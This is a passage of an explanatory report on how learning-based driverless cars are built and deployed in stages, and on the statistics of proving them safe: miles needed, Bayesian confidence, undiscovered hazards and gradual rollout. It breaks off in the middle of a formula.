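# Safety of learning-based autonomous vehicles and the staged roadmaps for deploying them

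## Learned driving systems and the stages of a deployment roadmap

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver while engaged. In late 2026 the most visible examples are robotaxis, driverless cars that passengers hail by phone. Companies run them in cities in the United States, China and the Middle East, with Europe some way behind. Much of the software is built with machine learning, which means engineers train it on examples of driving instead of writing rules for its behaviour. Nobody can prove in advance that such software will act correctly in every situation on a public road, and the worst crashes are so rare that a small fleet could drive for years without having one. Developers therefore proceed in stages, from simulation to test cars with a human at the wheel, then to a small driverless service and a larger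 one. A deployment roadmap sets out these stages, the evidence a developer needs before entering each one, and the conditions for stopping or going back.

### How the software drives

Driving software does four jobs many times a second. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as a cyclist eight metres ahead who is drifting left. Prediction estimates where the cyclist and other road users will be over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a path and speed for the car based on those estimates, and control converts them into steering, throttle and brake commands. The sensors are cameras, usually with radar and often with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Many systems also locate the car on a detailed map that the company prepared beforehand.

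In a modular system, separate programs handle perception, prediction, planning and control, and pass their results along through fixed interfaces. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) calls this the rule-based approach. Early versions did rely heavily on rules, but the label is now misleading. Perception has consisted largely of neural networks for years, developers usually train prediction too, and planning is moving the same way. Only control is still normally built with conventional engineering. A modular system can therefore consist almost wholly of learned components, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than hand-written rules. It is still modular because an engineer can inspect the interfaces between components. If the car drove at a cyclist, the engineer can check the logs to see whether perception missed the cyclist or the planner chose a bad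 path after the cyclist had been detected.

An end-to-end model is a single trained network, or a chain of networks trained jointly, that maps sensor data to a driving path or control commands. Training adjusts every layer to reduce the error in the final driving output, so the network's internal representation of the scene adapts to whatever helps the driving. A modular system represents a cyclist as a box with a position and a speed, so its planner may never receive the glance over the shoulder that signals a coming swerve. An end-to-end model can use that glance, but the developer loses most of the intermediate outputs that a person could inspect. A jointly trained chain keeps some of them, such as a list of detected objects, though nothing guarantees that the final path depends on that list.

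In 2024, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with one network. The network was trained on video of human driving, according to The Express Tribune's *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). Nebot and Berrio Perez think this approach copes better with unusual situations because large fleets supply so much data. They may be right, but they report "strong performance" in Tesla's first robotaxi pilot without giving a crash rate or an intervention rate.

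Training usually has two steps. In the first, imitation learning, the network receives recordings of human driving, predicts what the driver did next, and adjusts its parameters to reduce the average error. Because the error is averaged, a situation that makes up one in a million of the recorded moments carries about a millionth of the weight, so the network can get it badly wrong with almost no effect on its score. The second step, reinforcement learning, addresses those cases. The model drives in simulation, receives a numerical reward for such things as keeping its distance and avoiding collisions, and shifts towards behaviour that scores higher. Engineers can generate as many sudden cut-ins and strange construction sites as their computing power allows. The Chinese robotaxi company Pony AI maintains in its third-quarter results filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), that only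 reinforcement learning can take its software past the limits of human driving data. Nebot and Berrio Perez expect the same step to make cars safer than human drivers, but concede that the gains depend on how well engineers design the reward and how faithful the simulator is.

### Who is driving, and where

SAE International, an engineers' association that writes vehicle standards, sorts driving automation into six levels. Level 0 covers cars with no sustained automation, although they may warn the driver or brake in an emergency. At Level 1, the system handles either steering or speed. At Level 2, it handles both, but a human has to watch the road constantly and correct its mistakes. A Level 3 system drives by itself under limited conditions, and the human may look away but must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system also drives only under limited conditions, but it needs nobody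 to take over. If a part fails or the weather worsens, the system itself has to bring the car to a safe stop. A Level 5 system would work like a Level 4 system but under all conditions.

For safety the line that matters most runs between Level 2 and Level 4. The levels describe who is responsible for watching the road, and they are no measure of skill. Tesla's supervised product can complete a whole trip, Nebot and Berrio Perez write, without the driver touching the controls. It is a Level 2 system all the same, because the driver must stay ready to intervene. (The industry likes to call such products "L2++", a grade that SAE does not have.)

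Crossing that line is much harder than it seems from a pleasant ride. Suppose a system makes one serious error every 10,000 miles. An owner supervising it might see about one a year and would probably think the car was excellent. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove 33.3 million miles in California alone in the third quarter of 2026, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. At the same error rate, its cars would have made about 3,300 serious errors in those three months, with nobody in the driver's seat to catch them.

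A Level 4 system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of places, road types, speeds, weather and times in which its developer designed it to drive. An ODD might be surface streets in one city, at up to 45 miles an hour, in any weather except snow. It can differ from both the area where a company has permission to operate and the area where passengers can get a car. Waymo's third-quarter filing with California's utilities regulator lists 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties, up from 1,796 tracts in five. Hubbard treats the increase as a statement of intent, because the public version hides the number of trips per tract. Companies also sometimes stop driving in part of an ODD. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed freeway driving at the end of July.

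Rider-only operation means driving with no human driver in the vehicle or controlling it remotely, though remote staff may give advice. In remote assistance, a car that has stopped or cannot interpret a scene sends its view to a person, who might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a way round, while the software keeps control of the steering and brakes. Hubbard counts 161,824 remote-assistance stops by Waymo's cars in California in the third quarter, or about 4 per 100 rides and about one every 200 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the need for remote staff seems to grow with the distance the fleet drives. Tesla's pilot in Austin, Texas, was not rider-only when it opened in June 2025, because an employee rode in the passenger seat and remote operators could observe the car and intervene.

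### The usual stages

Roadmaps differ between companies, but most pass through something like the following sequence.

1. Offline testing. The developer runs the software on recorded drives, in simulation and on closed tracks. It has to show that the software handles the situations engineers already know about, and that a new version has not broken something the old one did well. Distance is cheap here. Baidu, which owns the Chinese robotaxi service Apollo Go, launched a simulator in November 2026 that can generate up to 100,000 km of driving a day. The company equates that with about three years of road testing by one car with a safety driver, according to The Express Tribune. How much those kilometres are worth depends on how closely simulated traffic behaves like the real kind.

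2. Supervised road testing. A trained safety driver sits at the wheel and takes over when the car seems about to go wrong. The developer wants to know how often, and where, the car would have crashed without that person. This is awkward to establish, because the person intervenes. Some developers also run the software in "shadow mode", in which a human drives and engineers compare the software's proposed actions with what the human did.

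3. Driverless testing with employees or invited passengers. Nobody on board can catch an error any more, so the developer must establish whether the car can cope with its own failures, such as a dead sensor or a lost connection. Pony.ai reached this point in Zagreb in September 2026, when it and its local partner Verne began carrying invited passengers along a 22-kilometre route, as announced in Pony AI's *Pony.ai and Verne Kick Off Fully Driverless Robotaxi Test Rides in Zagreb* (2026).

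4. Limited public service. Ordinary people now take ordinary trips, in a small area and usually with a waiting list. The distance begins to add up, and the company can start to find out whether its cars crash less often than human drivers on the same streets. Waymo opened Denver, San Diego and Tampa in this gradual way in September 2026, after tens of thousands of people had signed up, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*.

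5. Expansion by area, road type, weather and fleet size, and sometimes to a new vehicle. Here the developer must show that evidence from the old conditions still holds in the new ones. Waymo has been changing several of these at once. In August 2026 it opened its new Ojai van to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, as Washenko (2026) reports in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*. Two months later it was adding nearly 250 square miles across five metropolitan areas within a week, according to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

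Expanding by adding cars can be risky even when the new cars drive the same streets with the same software, because cars that share software and a data connection can fail together. On the evening of 31 March 2026, a system failure stranded Apollo Go cars on the roads of Wuhan, about a hundred of them according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). The same fault in a pilot fleet of five would have caused only a local disruption. The service in effect went back a stage on the roadmap. Apollo Go suspended it across the city the next day and reopened it about four months later in three districts, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Industry observers cited in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) said the reopened area left out the crowded centre.

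At every stage of the roadmap, developers face the difficulty that only driverless operation can produce the evidence that would settle whether it is safe. In the United States, a little over one person dies for every 100 million miles of driving, so a developer who wants to show that its cars kill fewer people has to run them for a very long way. Baidu's conversion implies that a supervised test car covers about 33,000 km (21,000 miles) a year. A hundred such cars would take nearly fifty years to reach 100 million miles, and the resulting record would still describe supervised cars rather than the driverless ones the developer plans to deploy. Simulation can cover the distance, but without assurance that the simulated world resembles the real one. The decision to remove the human must therefore rest on indirect evidence, and a good roadmap keeps the number of people at risk small while the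 direct evidence is collected.

### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo clearly leads in the United States. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* reports, citing the news site Semafor's unnamed sources, that the company has roughly 4,000 cars and wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. It reached 14 cities with its September openings. The most reliable numbers come from California, where operators must report to the state. There were 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week, by Hubbard's calculation. Waymo had no passenger aboard for 47.9% of the miles it drove in the state in the third quarter, so mileage is a poor measure of how many people it carries. Tesla is also trying to expand its robotaxi fleet, the Cybercab.

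Apollo Go is the largest operator in China. By October it had a presence in 30 cities worldwide and had driven more than 390 million km, about 34 million of them in the third quarter, according to *百度Q3财报*, a report on Baidu's results (杨, 2026). Waymo drove more than that in California alone in the same quarter, about 54 million km, though Wuhan, Apollo Go's biggest driverless zone, was closed for the quarter's first month. Only part of Apollo Go's total distance was fully driverless, a little over 240 million km when the total was 350 million, according to FintecDaily.

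Its two main Chinese rivals, Pony AI and WeRide, publish fleet counts. Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and aims to have 3,500 by the end of the year. Its service area in Guangzhou now exceeds 1,000 square kilometres. WeRide had more than 2,300 robotaxis on 31 October, about 600 of them in the Middle East, according to its third-quarter filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). The filing also gives a larger figure of about 4,100 Level 4 vehicles, but WeRide makes driverless buses and street sweepers as well. Fleets grew over the year even though the Chinese authorities stopped issuing robotaxi permits for several months after the Wuhan failure, resuming in July. Morgan Stanley thinks China could have a million robotaxis by 2035.

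European services are smaller and mostly at earlier stages. WeRide runs a bus at Zurich Airport with no safety operator on board. Pony AI opened a ride-hailing service in Zagreb in April 2026 and had driven just over 200,000 km there by the end of October, when only invited passengers could take its fully driverless rides. WeRide and Uber plan to open in Madrid by the end of 2026 (Monika, 2026, *WeRide targets Madrid Robotaxi service launch by end-2026*). However, WeRide's November filing describes a licence for testing and the start of mapping work, so a public driverless launch there by the end of the year would be very quick. Apollo Go began testing in London in July with safety operators in the cars, starting in the borough of Brent, and hopes to carry the public from 2027 if regulators agree (Telecompaper, *Baidu, Lyft start testing autonomous ride-hailing platform in London*).

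## Setting the safety target and calculating the miles needed to prove it

Someone has to decide how safe a driverless car must be before anyone can calculate how many miles of driving would prove that it meets that target. Regulators and engineers mostly choose among a positive risk balance, the absence of unreasonable risk, and the standard of a careful and competent driver. A car could meet one of these targets and fail another.

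### Three targets

An ADS has a positive risk balance if it causes less harm than comparable human driving. German regulation comes close to this target by requiring test cases that can show an automated vehicle to be safer than human-driven ones, as Nolte, Brettin and colleagues note in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025). Another clause requires only that the vehicle add no significant danger beyond the usual risk of local traffic, so a car as safe as human drivers would pass. Other clauses, taken literally, forbid any danger to life and limb, so no vehicle could get a permit.

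A risk balance is attractive because people can count crashes and compare the totals, but a total doesn't show who is harmed. Suppose human drivers in some region cause 100 deaths a year, 80 among vehicle occupants and 20 among pedestrians. Robotaxis then take over the same driving, and deaths fall to 70, with 30 among occupants and 40 among pedestrians. The balance is positive, yet twice as many pedestrians die. The total also requires weighting crashes by severity. If an ADS prevents many minor collisions but causes a few more fatal ones, whether the balance is positive depends on how much a minor injury counts relative to a death.

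The car industry's main standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a dead sensor. ISO 21448 covers cases where every part works as built but the design is inadequate, such as when the cameras cannot pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. In both standards, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and engineers assess each hazard separately. A known defect can therefore be an unreasonable risk even in a fleet that crashes less than human drivers do overall.

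Neither standard fixes how much risk is reasonable. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Risk Management Core* that this used to matter less because the driver of a car with driver assistance could overrule the system, so the driver's ability served as a stand-in for acceptable risk. An ADS has no such driver, and European Union rules leave each manufacturer to define its own acceptance criteria. Those rules and the UN regulation on Level 3 systems do define "unreasonable" in the same words, and this engineering definition also relies on comparison with a human driver. Risk is unreasonable if it is higher, for occupants and other road users, than with a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle.

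Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles. Under these, authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the roads should be safer than they would be without these vehicles. "Careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human driving, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. The government published draft principles in June 2026 in the consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). The insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) expects the final version to go before Parliament in 2027.

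The draft sets no numerical target. The government argues that British trials will be too small for some years to produce statistically significant crash rates, and in any case crash statistics arrive only after it has authorised the cars. The draft instead describes how the car should behave, for instance by anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The government reasons that if cars behave as careful and competent drivers do, the fleet will be as safe as those drivers. This inference is weaker than it looks. A short driving test tells an examiner a lot about a person, because someone who copes with forty minutes of traffic seldom fails to recognise a bus the next day, but nobody has established that the same is true of a neural network.

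### Which drivers, which harms

Average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or on the phone. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, gives a US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles of driving in 2013. Alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes. On the generous assumption that sober drivers would have avoided all of those crashes, the death rate for sober driving would be about 0.64 per 100 million miles. An ADS could therefore be considerably safer than the average driver and still be less safe than a sober one.

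The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA) has warned the British government that aggregate comparisons can mask such differences. To avoid this, comparison data under the draft principles should represent drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. This is sensible but hard to do, because calculating a crash rate for these drivers requires knowing both how many crashes they have and how many miles they drive. Police may test a driver for alcohol after a crash, but nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive without one.

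The rules also differ on what counts as harm. Nolte and colleagues find that UN and EU rules deal mainly with injury and death, while the British Act also connects safety with traffic offences and inconvenience to the public. This difference matters for driverless fleets because the Wuhan failure would barely affect a balance of injuries, even though the stranded robotaxis caused trouble for many people.

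Only the British draft deals directly with risk that shifts from one group to another. It says automated vehicles should improve safety "for all" and avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. The 40 pedestrian deaths in the example above would presumably violate that principle. The draft does not define "disproportionate", so a rise from 20 to 22 might be acceptable. Checking each group separately also takes more driving. If pedestrians make up a fifth of road deaths, a company must drive about five times as far to show that its cars are no worse for pedestrians than human drivers.

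### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose an ADS causes deaths at an unknown but constant average rate of λ per mile, and that each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − λ, so the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − λ)ⁿ. For small λ this is almost exactly e^(−λn), the Poisson probability of no events when the expected number is λn.

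The next step is to find how large λ could be before a clean record would be surprising. With the customary cut-off of 5%, the calculation runs:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / n = 2.996 / n ≈ 3 / n

After n miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on the death rate per mile is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no deaths in n miles would be below 5%. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the car's death rate is below the limit, because that claim also depends on how plausible different death rates were before the driving began.

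Rearranged, the formula gives the distance a developer needs: n = 3/λ, where λ is now the rate it wants to rule out. The fleet must drive the distance over which human drivers would be expected to cause three deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is about 275 million miles. At the sober driver's rate of 0.64, it is about 465 million, so a stricter target also takes more miles to prove.

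Less severe crashes are more common, so evidence about them accumulates sooner. Waymo reports that over 271.3 million rider-only miles up to June 2026, its vehicles had 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95%. These figures imply that human drivers would have had about 0.21 such crashes per million miles. A fleet could show that it is no worse than this benchmark by driving about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash, roughly a twentieth of the distance needed for deaths. This would be only indirect evidence about deaths, because an ADS might be excellent at avoiding collisions at city junctions and still have a rare fault that causes fatal crashes at high speed.

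A small sample can make a fleet look safer than it is. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had no crashes causing serious or fatal injuries in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. But a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time, since e^(−1.2) is 0.30. The Atlanta record alone cannot rule out a rate of such crashes two and a half times the human one.

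Once deaths occur, the same method still works, but the required distance grows.

| Deaths observed | 95% upper limit on the expected number | Miles needed to show a rate no higher than 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |
| 10 | 16.96 | 1,556 million |

A single death is too little data to establish how safe a system is. When a Tesla driver died in May 2016 while using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, Tesla owners had driven 130 million miles with it, according to Scientific American's *When It Comes to Safety, Autonomous Cars Are Still "Teen Drivers"*. That rate, about 0.77 deaths per 100 million miles, looks slightly better than the national average, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 4.3. Autopilot with a supervising human could therefore have been anywhere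 from fifty times safer than ordinary driving to four times more dangerous.

### Why small improvements take billions of miles

Showing that a car is no worse than human drivers is easier than showing that it is slightly better. Kalra and Paddock considered a fleet whose true death rate is 20% below the human one, or 0.872 per 100 million miles. Over 5 billion miles, the fleet would cause about 43 deaths on average, where human drivers would cause about 54. A count of 43 varies by chance by about 6.6, its square root, in either direction, so the difference of 11 deaths is only just large enough to pass a 95% test. The fleet would fail by chance in about half of such trials, even though it is safer.

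To raise the chance of success to 80%, the fleet needs more than 11 billion miles. The general formula is:

n = λ₁ × [(z₁ + z₂) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

Here λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ is the fleet's true rate. The value z₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and z₂ is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Because the difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, small improvements take many more miles to prove than large ones. If the fleet is only 5% better than human drivers, the distance rises to 215 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous". For reported injuries, which were about 70 times as common as deaths, proving a 20% improvement takes 161 million miles.

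Even these distances are optimistic, because the formula treats the human rate as known and fixed. Many injuries and crashes go unreported, and the American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. If a company takes ten years to beat the benchmark, human drivers in newer cars may also have beaten it by then.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety". They calculated that a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion needed to prove a 20% reduction in deaths. At the time, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it would cover 275 million miles in about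 16 months, but 11 billion would still take half a century.

Large improvements take fewer miles to prove. If a fleet's true death rate were 80% below the human rate, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to prove that it was safer, even with two deaths along the way. Waymo could cover that distance in under three years. The arithmetic from 2016 still holds, but its pessimism depends on fleets being small and the improvement modest. However, only a large driverless service accumulates miles this quickly, so the proof still comes after the decision to remove the human driver.

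### What prior evidence buys

The same problem came up long before robotaxis. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered software for uses such as flight control, where regulators want less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Under the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take three billion failure-free hours, which is more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that testing alone could not justify confidence at that level, and that much of the justification would have to come from other evidence.

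Developers have other evidence before a car goes on the road, such as simulation results, design reviews and tests of emergency braking. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with road miles. An assessor first assigns a probability to every possible death rate, then updates those probabilities using the driving record. But nobody can justify a probability for every possible rate, and when a fleet has had few or no deaths, the result depends heavily on the probabilities the assessor chose at the start.

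In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only beliefs that he or she can defend, and the method searches all the prior distributions consistent with them for the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied CBI to Kalra and Paddock's question in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Their assessor holds two beliefs. The first is that, with probability θ, the car already meets an engineering goal of ε deaths per mile, a hundredth of the rate for human drivers. The second is that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres burst and engines fail.

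If no deaths have occurred, the most pessimistic curve is simple. It places the probability θ exactly at the goal, and all the rest just above p, the death rate that the developer wants to rule out. The confidence that the true rate is no higher than p after n miles is then at least:

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

With p at the human rate and θ at 90%, confidence reaches 95% after 69 million miles, a quarter of the classical 275 million. With θ at 10%, it takes 476 million. The formula also gives results that Zhao and colleagues do not emphasize. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs 273 million miles, almost the same as the classical answer, and one who starts with 95% needs none because that is already the required confidence.

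The saving therefore depends on how well the prior belief is justified. The most promising justification is a simple safety system, separate from the learned components, that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Another is the track record of similar designs that passed similar checks. But 90% confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers is a very strong belief to hold before the car has driven on a public road. Zhao, Robu and colleagues call justifying sufficiently strong prior beliefs an unsolved problem in the earlier version of this work, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019).

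Under CBI, a developer also cannot claim a death rate below the engineering goal ε, however long the clean record grows, because the assessor expressed no belief about lower rates. Within these limits, an assessor can apply the method again at each stage of a rollout.

If a crash kills someone after the fleet has driven 69 million miles and reached 95% confidence, the confidence guaranteed by Zhao and colleagues' theorem falls to about two in a million. To get back to 95%, the fleet would need a total of about 1.6 billion miles with no second death.

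The collapse happens because the method looks for the worst case. The assessor believed only that the car probably met the goal or did better. After a death, the most pessimistic assumption consistent with that belief is that a car meeting the goal would have the lowest death rate allowed, one in 10¹⁵ miles. A car that safe would almost certainly not kill anyone in 69 million miles, so the death counts almost entirely as evidence that the car does not meet the goal.

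This is probably too harsh. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so at that floor the whole country would have one road death in more than three centuries. Other people's cars would hit even a perfect driver more often than that. If the assessor can defend a floor of one death in 100 billion miles, the total falls from 1.6 billion miles to about 0.7 billion, still ten times the original 69 million. A developer that relies on strong prior beliefs to enter service early should decide before the first death what it will do when those beliefs fail, because it will find it hard to justify a new floor afterwards.

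### Hazards nobody has met yet

Everything so far concerns the overall rate of deaths or crashes. Engineers also want to find and remove the causes, and rarity makes that difficult in a different way.

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the scarcity of dangerous events hurts training as much as testing. During training, a computer estimates from a batch of driving data how to adjust the network. Most of the batch is uneventful and contributes almost nothing to the safety of the result, but it still adds random noise to the estimate. If one moment in a million is critical, the variance of the estimate is at least a million times greater than if engineers could pick out the critical moments and ignore the rest. They would need about a million times as much data for the same precision. (The calculation assumes that uneventful moments are as noisy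 as critical ones, which Liu and Feng consider most realistic at the start of training.)

Picking out the critical moments is hard. A collection of crashes would not be enough, because the network also has to learn from near misses that the car handled well. Even a recording of a crash shows mostly ordinary driving until somebody does something unexpected. Weather, light, road layout and human behaviour also combine in so many ways that dangerous combinations can be common as a group even though each one hardly ever recurs.

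Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of hazard that the software cannot handle, and a car meets each kind once in a billion miles on average. The car then meets a hazard of some kind about once in a million miles, so a test fleet that drives 100 million miles should have about 100 such encounters. The chance that the fleet meets any particular kind at least once is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. It will therefore have discovered about 95 kinds, and about 905 will remain unknown.

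Suppose the engineers fix every hazard they have met, perfectly and without side effects. After 100 million miles and 95 repairs, the rate of dangerous encounters falls from 1 per million miles to 0.905, so the car is less than 10% safer. A tenfold improvement would take 2.3 billion miles.

A second car might have only ten kinds of hazard, each of which it meets once in 10 million miles. Its overall rate is also one per million miles, so nobody could tell the two cars apart from their crash statistics at the start. But 100 million miles would almost certainly reveal all ten kinds, and the engineers could then remove them. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when much of the total risk lies in kinds of event that are each very rare, as with the 1,000 hazards. For a roadmap, the shape of the distribution matters as much as the current crash rate, because it determines how much safer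 the car will get with experience.

Developers can estimate how often undiscovered kinds of hazard will occur by counting the kinds they have seen exactly once. If N₁ kinds have appeared exactly once in n miles, the combined rate of all the kinds not yet seen is about N₁/n per mile. The statistician I. J. Good published the basic method, now called the Good–Turing estimate, in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

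A hazard that occurs at a rate of λ per mile has probability e^(−λn) of not appearing in n miles, so on average it contributes λe^(−λn) to the undiscovered rate. The probability that it appears exactly once is λn·e^(−λn), which is n times that contribution. Summed over all hazards, the expected number seen exactly once is n times the expected undiscovered rate, so we can estimate that rate by dividing the number of hazards seen exactly once by n. We don't need to know how many kinds of hazard exist or how common each one is.

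In the example, about 90 of the 95 discovered kinds of failure would have appeared exactly once. Dividing 90 by 100 million miles gives about 0.9 encounters with undiscovered kinds per million miles, which is the correct rate. The typical error of this estimate is about 0.1. If almost every failure in the log is the first of its kind, most of the danger comes from kinds the fleet has not yet met, whereas a log of nearly all repeats means the fleet has met most of what those roads contain.

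A 1956 extension by Good and G. H. Toulmin predicts how many new kinds will appear if the fleet drives the same distance again, which here would be about 86. The statistician Anne Chao's 1984 estimator gives a minimum number of undiscovered kinds by dividing the square of the number seen once by twice the number seen twice. Here it would average about 905, but only four or five kinds would have been seen twice, so one or two more or fewer would change the estimate by hundreds.

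All of these methods depend on how engineers group hazards into kinds. Filing every fallen object under "debris" leaves few one-off events and gives a more reassuring estimate than separating ladders from mattresses in the same log. The methods also count only the hazards that someone noticed, and they don't indicate how severe the next new kind will be, which could range from a scraped bumper to several deaths.

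### Assumptions that fail in practice

The calculations above assume that the software and driving conditions stay the same and that each mile is independent of the others, but none of these assumptions holds for a robotaxi fleet.

Developers change their software constantly. If Waymo released a new version every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles before being replaced. If no serious-injury crashes occurred in those miles, that would be just enough to show that such crashes are no more common than with human drivers, but far too little to show the same for deaths. The company's total of 271.3 million miles therefore combines the records of many different software versions.

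Zhao and colleagues suggest that a constant rate may still be a fair approximation if a separate, unchanging safety system prevents most crashes. Without such a system, the developer has to argue that the new version is at least as good as the old one. Steady improvement over earlier versions does not prove this, because the latest change might have broken the trend, as Zhao and colleagues noted in 2019, and the record would not show it until the next failure.

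Driving conditions change whenever a service grows, and even a stable service encounters some conditions more often than others. When the RAND report appeared, a member of an engineers' mailing list calculated that 100 cars could show in a year of driving, with 95% confidence, that they matched the human crash rate. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, replied that this held only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers had faced. If a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, but only 1% of them at night in heavy rain, the upper limit on its death rate in those conditions is about 109 per 100 million miles, a hundred times the human average. The overall record is therefore almost no evidence that the fleet is safe at night in heavy rain, although it may be.

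Fatal crashes are not independent because the cars share software, maps and data connections. If one underlying fault typically kills ten people before anyone can stop the fleet, n miles without a death put an upper bound of 3/n on the rate of such faults, but only 30/n on the rate of deaths. The fleet would need to drive ten times as far for the same assurance.

Some shared faults, such as an expired security certificate or a failure at a data centre, depend on time and hardly at all on distance. If a fault strikes the whole fleet once in ten years on average, a company that drives its 275 million miles in 16 months has about an 87% chance of not seeing it in that time, and doubling the number of cars would not help. The company can learn about such a fault only by waiting for it or provoking it in a test.

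## Planning a gradual rollout while safety is still uncertain

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes the decision to launch a driverless car as circular, because only driving at scale can establish how safe the car is, but nobody can justify driving at scale until they know how safe it is.

In a gradual rollout, the developer uses the safety record of a few cars to decide how many to add. The difficulty is judging how strongly a short, clean record indicates that the cars are safe.

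### Launching on an expectation

Conventional safety engineering assumes that the first unit a company sells is already as safe as the product will ever need to be. Koopman and Wagner doubt that anyone can show this for a car that depends on machine learning. They would let a developer launch with evidence that the car can be expected to meet its safety target, even though its true safety could turn out to be worse, provided the developer reduces that uncertainty quickly once the cars are in service.

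This approach, called Positive Trust Balance, has four parts. The developer first does as much analysis, simulation and road testing as is feasible. It also follows established engineering standards, including good practice in machine learning, such as never training a network on the data reserved for checking its safety. Once the cars are in service, it investigates near misses as well as crashes, using safety performance indicators, which are measured quantities tied to specific claims in the safety case. Finally, it needs a safety culture strong enough that people act on bad news.

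Koopman and Wagner give an example of how much doubt even a very large test programme leaves. A developer simulates 10 billion miles, using 100 million miles of recorded driving to build the simulations and 10 million miles of road tests to check them, and nothing goes wrong. But an event that happens on average once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings and a 90% chance of being absent from the road tests. If the recordings miss it, the simulations will include it only if an engineer happens to imagine it. Many different rare events could together still cause frequent trouble, like the 1,000 hazards in the earlier example.

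A developer could easily abuse this approach by treating it as permission to launch a mediocre car and repair it later with software updates. Koopman and Wagner explicitly rule this out, along with using the immaturity of machine learning as an excuse to neglect well-known practice elsewhere. They accept lower confidence in the estimate of the car's safety at launch, but the best estimate must still meet the target on the first day. They also reject waiting for several fatal crashes before fixing a problem. They don't provide a way to calculate how large the first fleet should be or how fast it may grow.

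### Bootstrapping confidence

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) consider how likely a fleet is to get through its next limited stretch of operation without a mishap, rather than the car's lifetime safety. A regulator or developer chooses a required probability, say 95%, and calculates how far the fleet can drive before the chance of having no mishaps drops below it. This distance, called the confidence horizon, increases as the fleet drives without a mishap, which allows more cars.

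The calculation uses conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method introduced earlier, and needs only one prior belief: with probability P, the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. It assumes nothing about how dangerous the system is otherwise. Suppose the fleet has driven a distance T without a mishap and wants to drive a further kT. Let y be the chance that a faulty system would have survived the first T. By Bayes' rule, the probability of no mishap in the further distance is:

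[P + (1 − P)y^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P)y]

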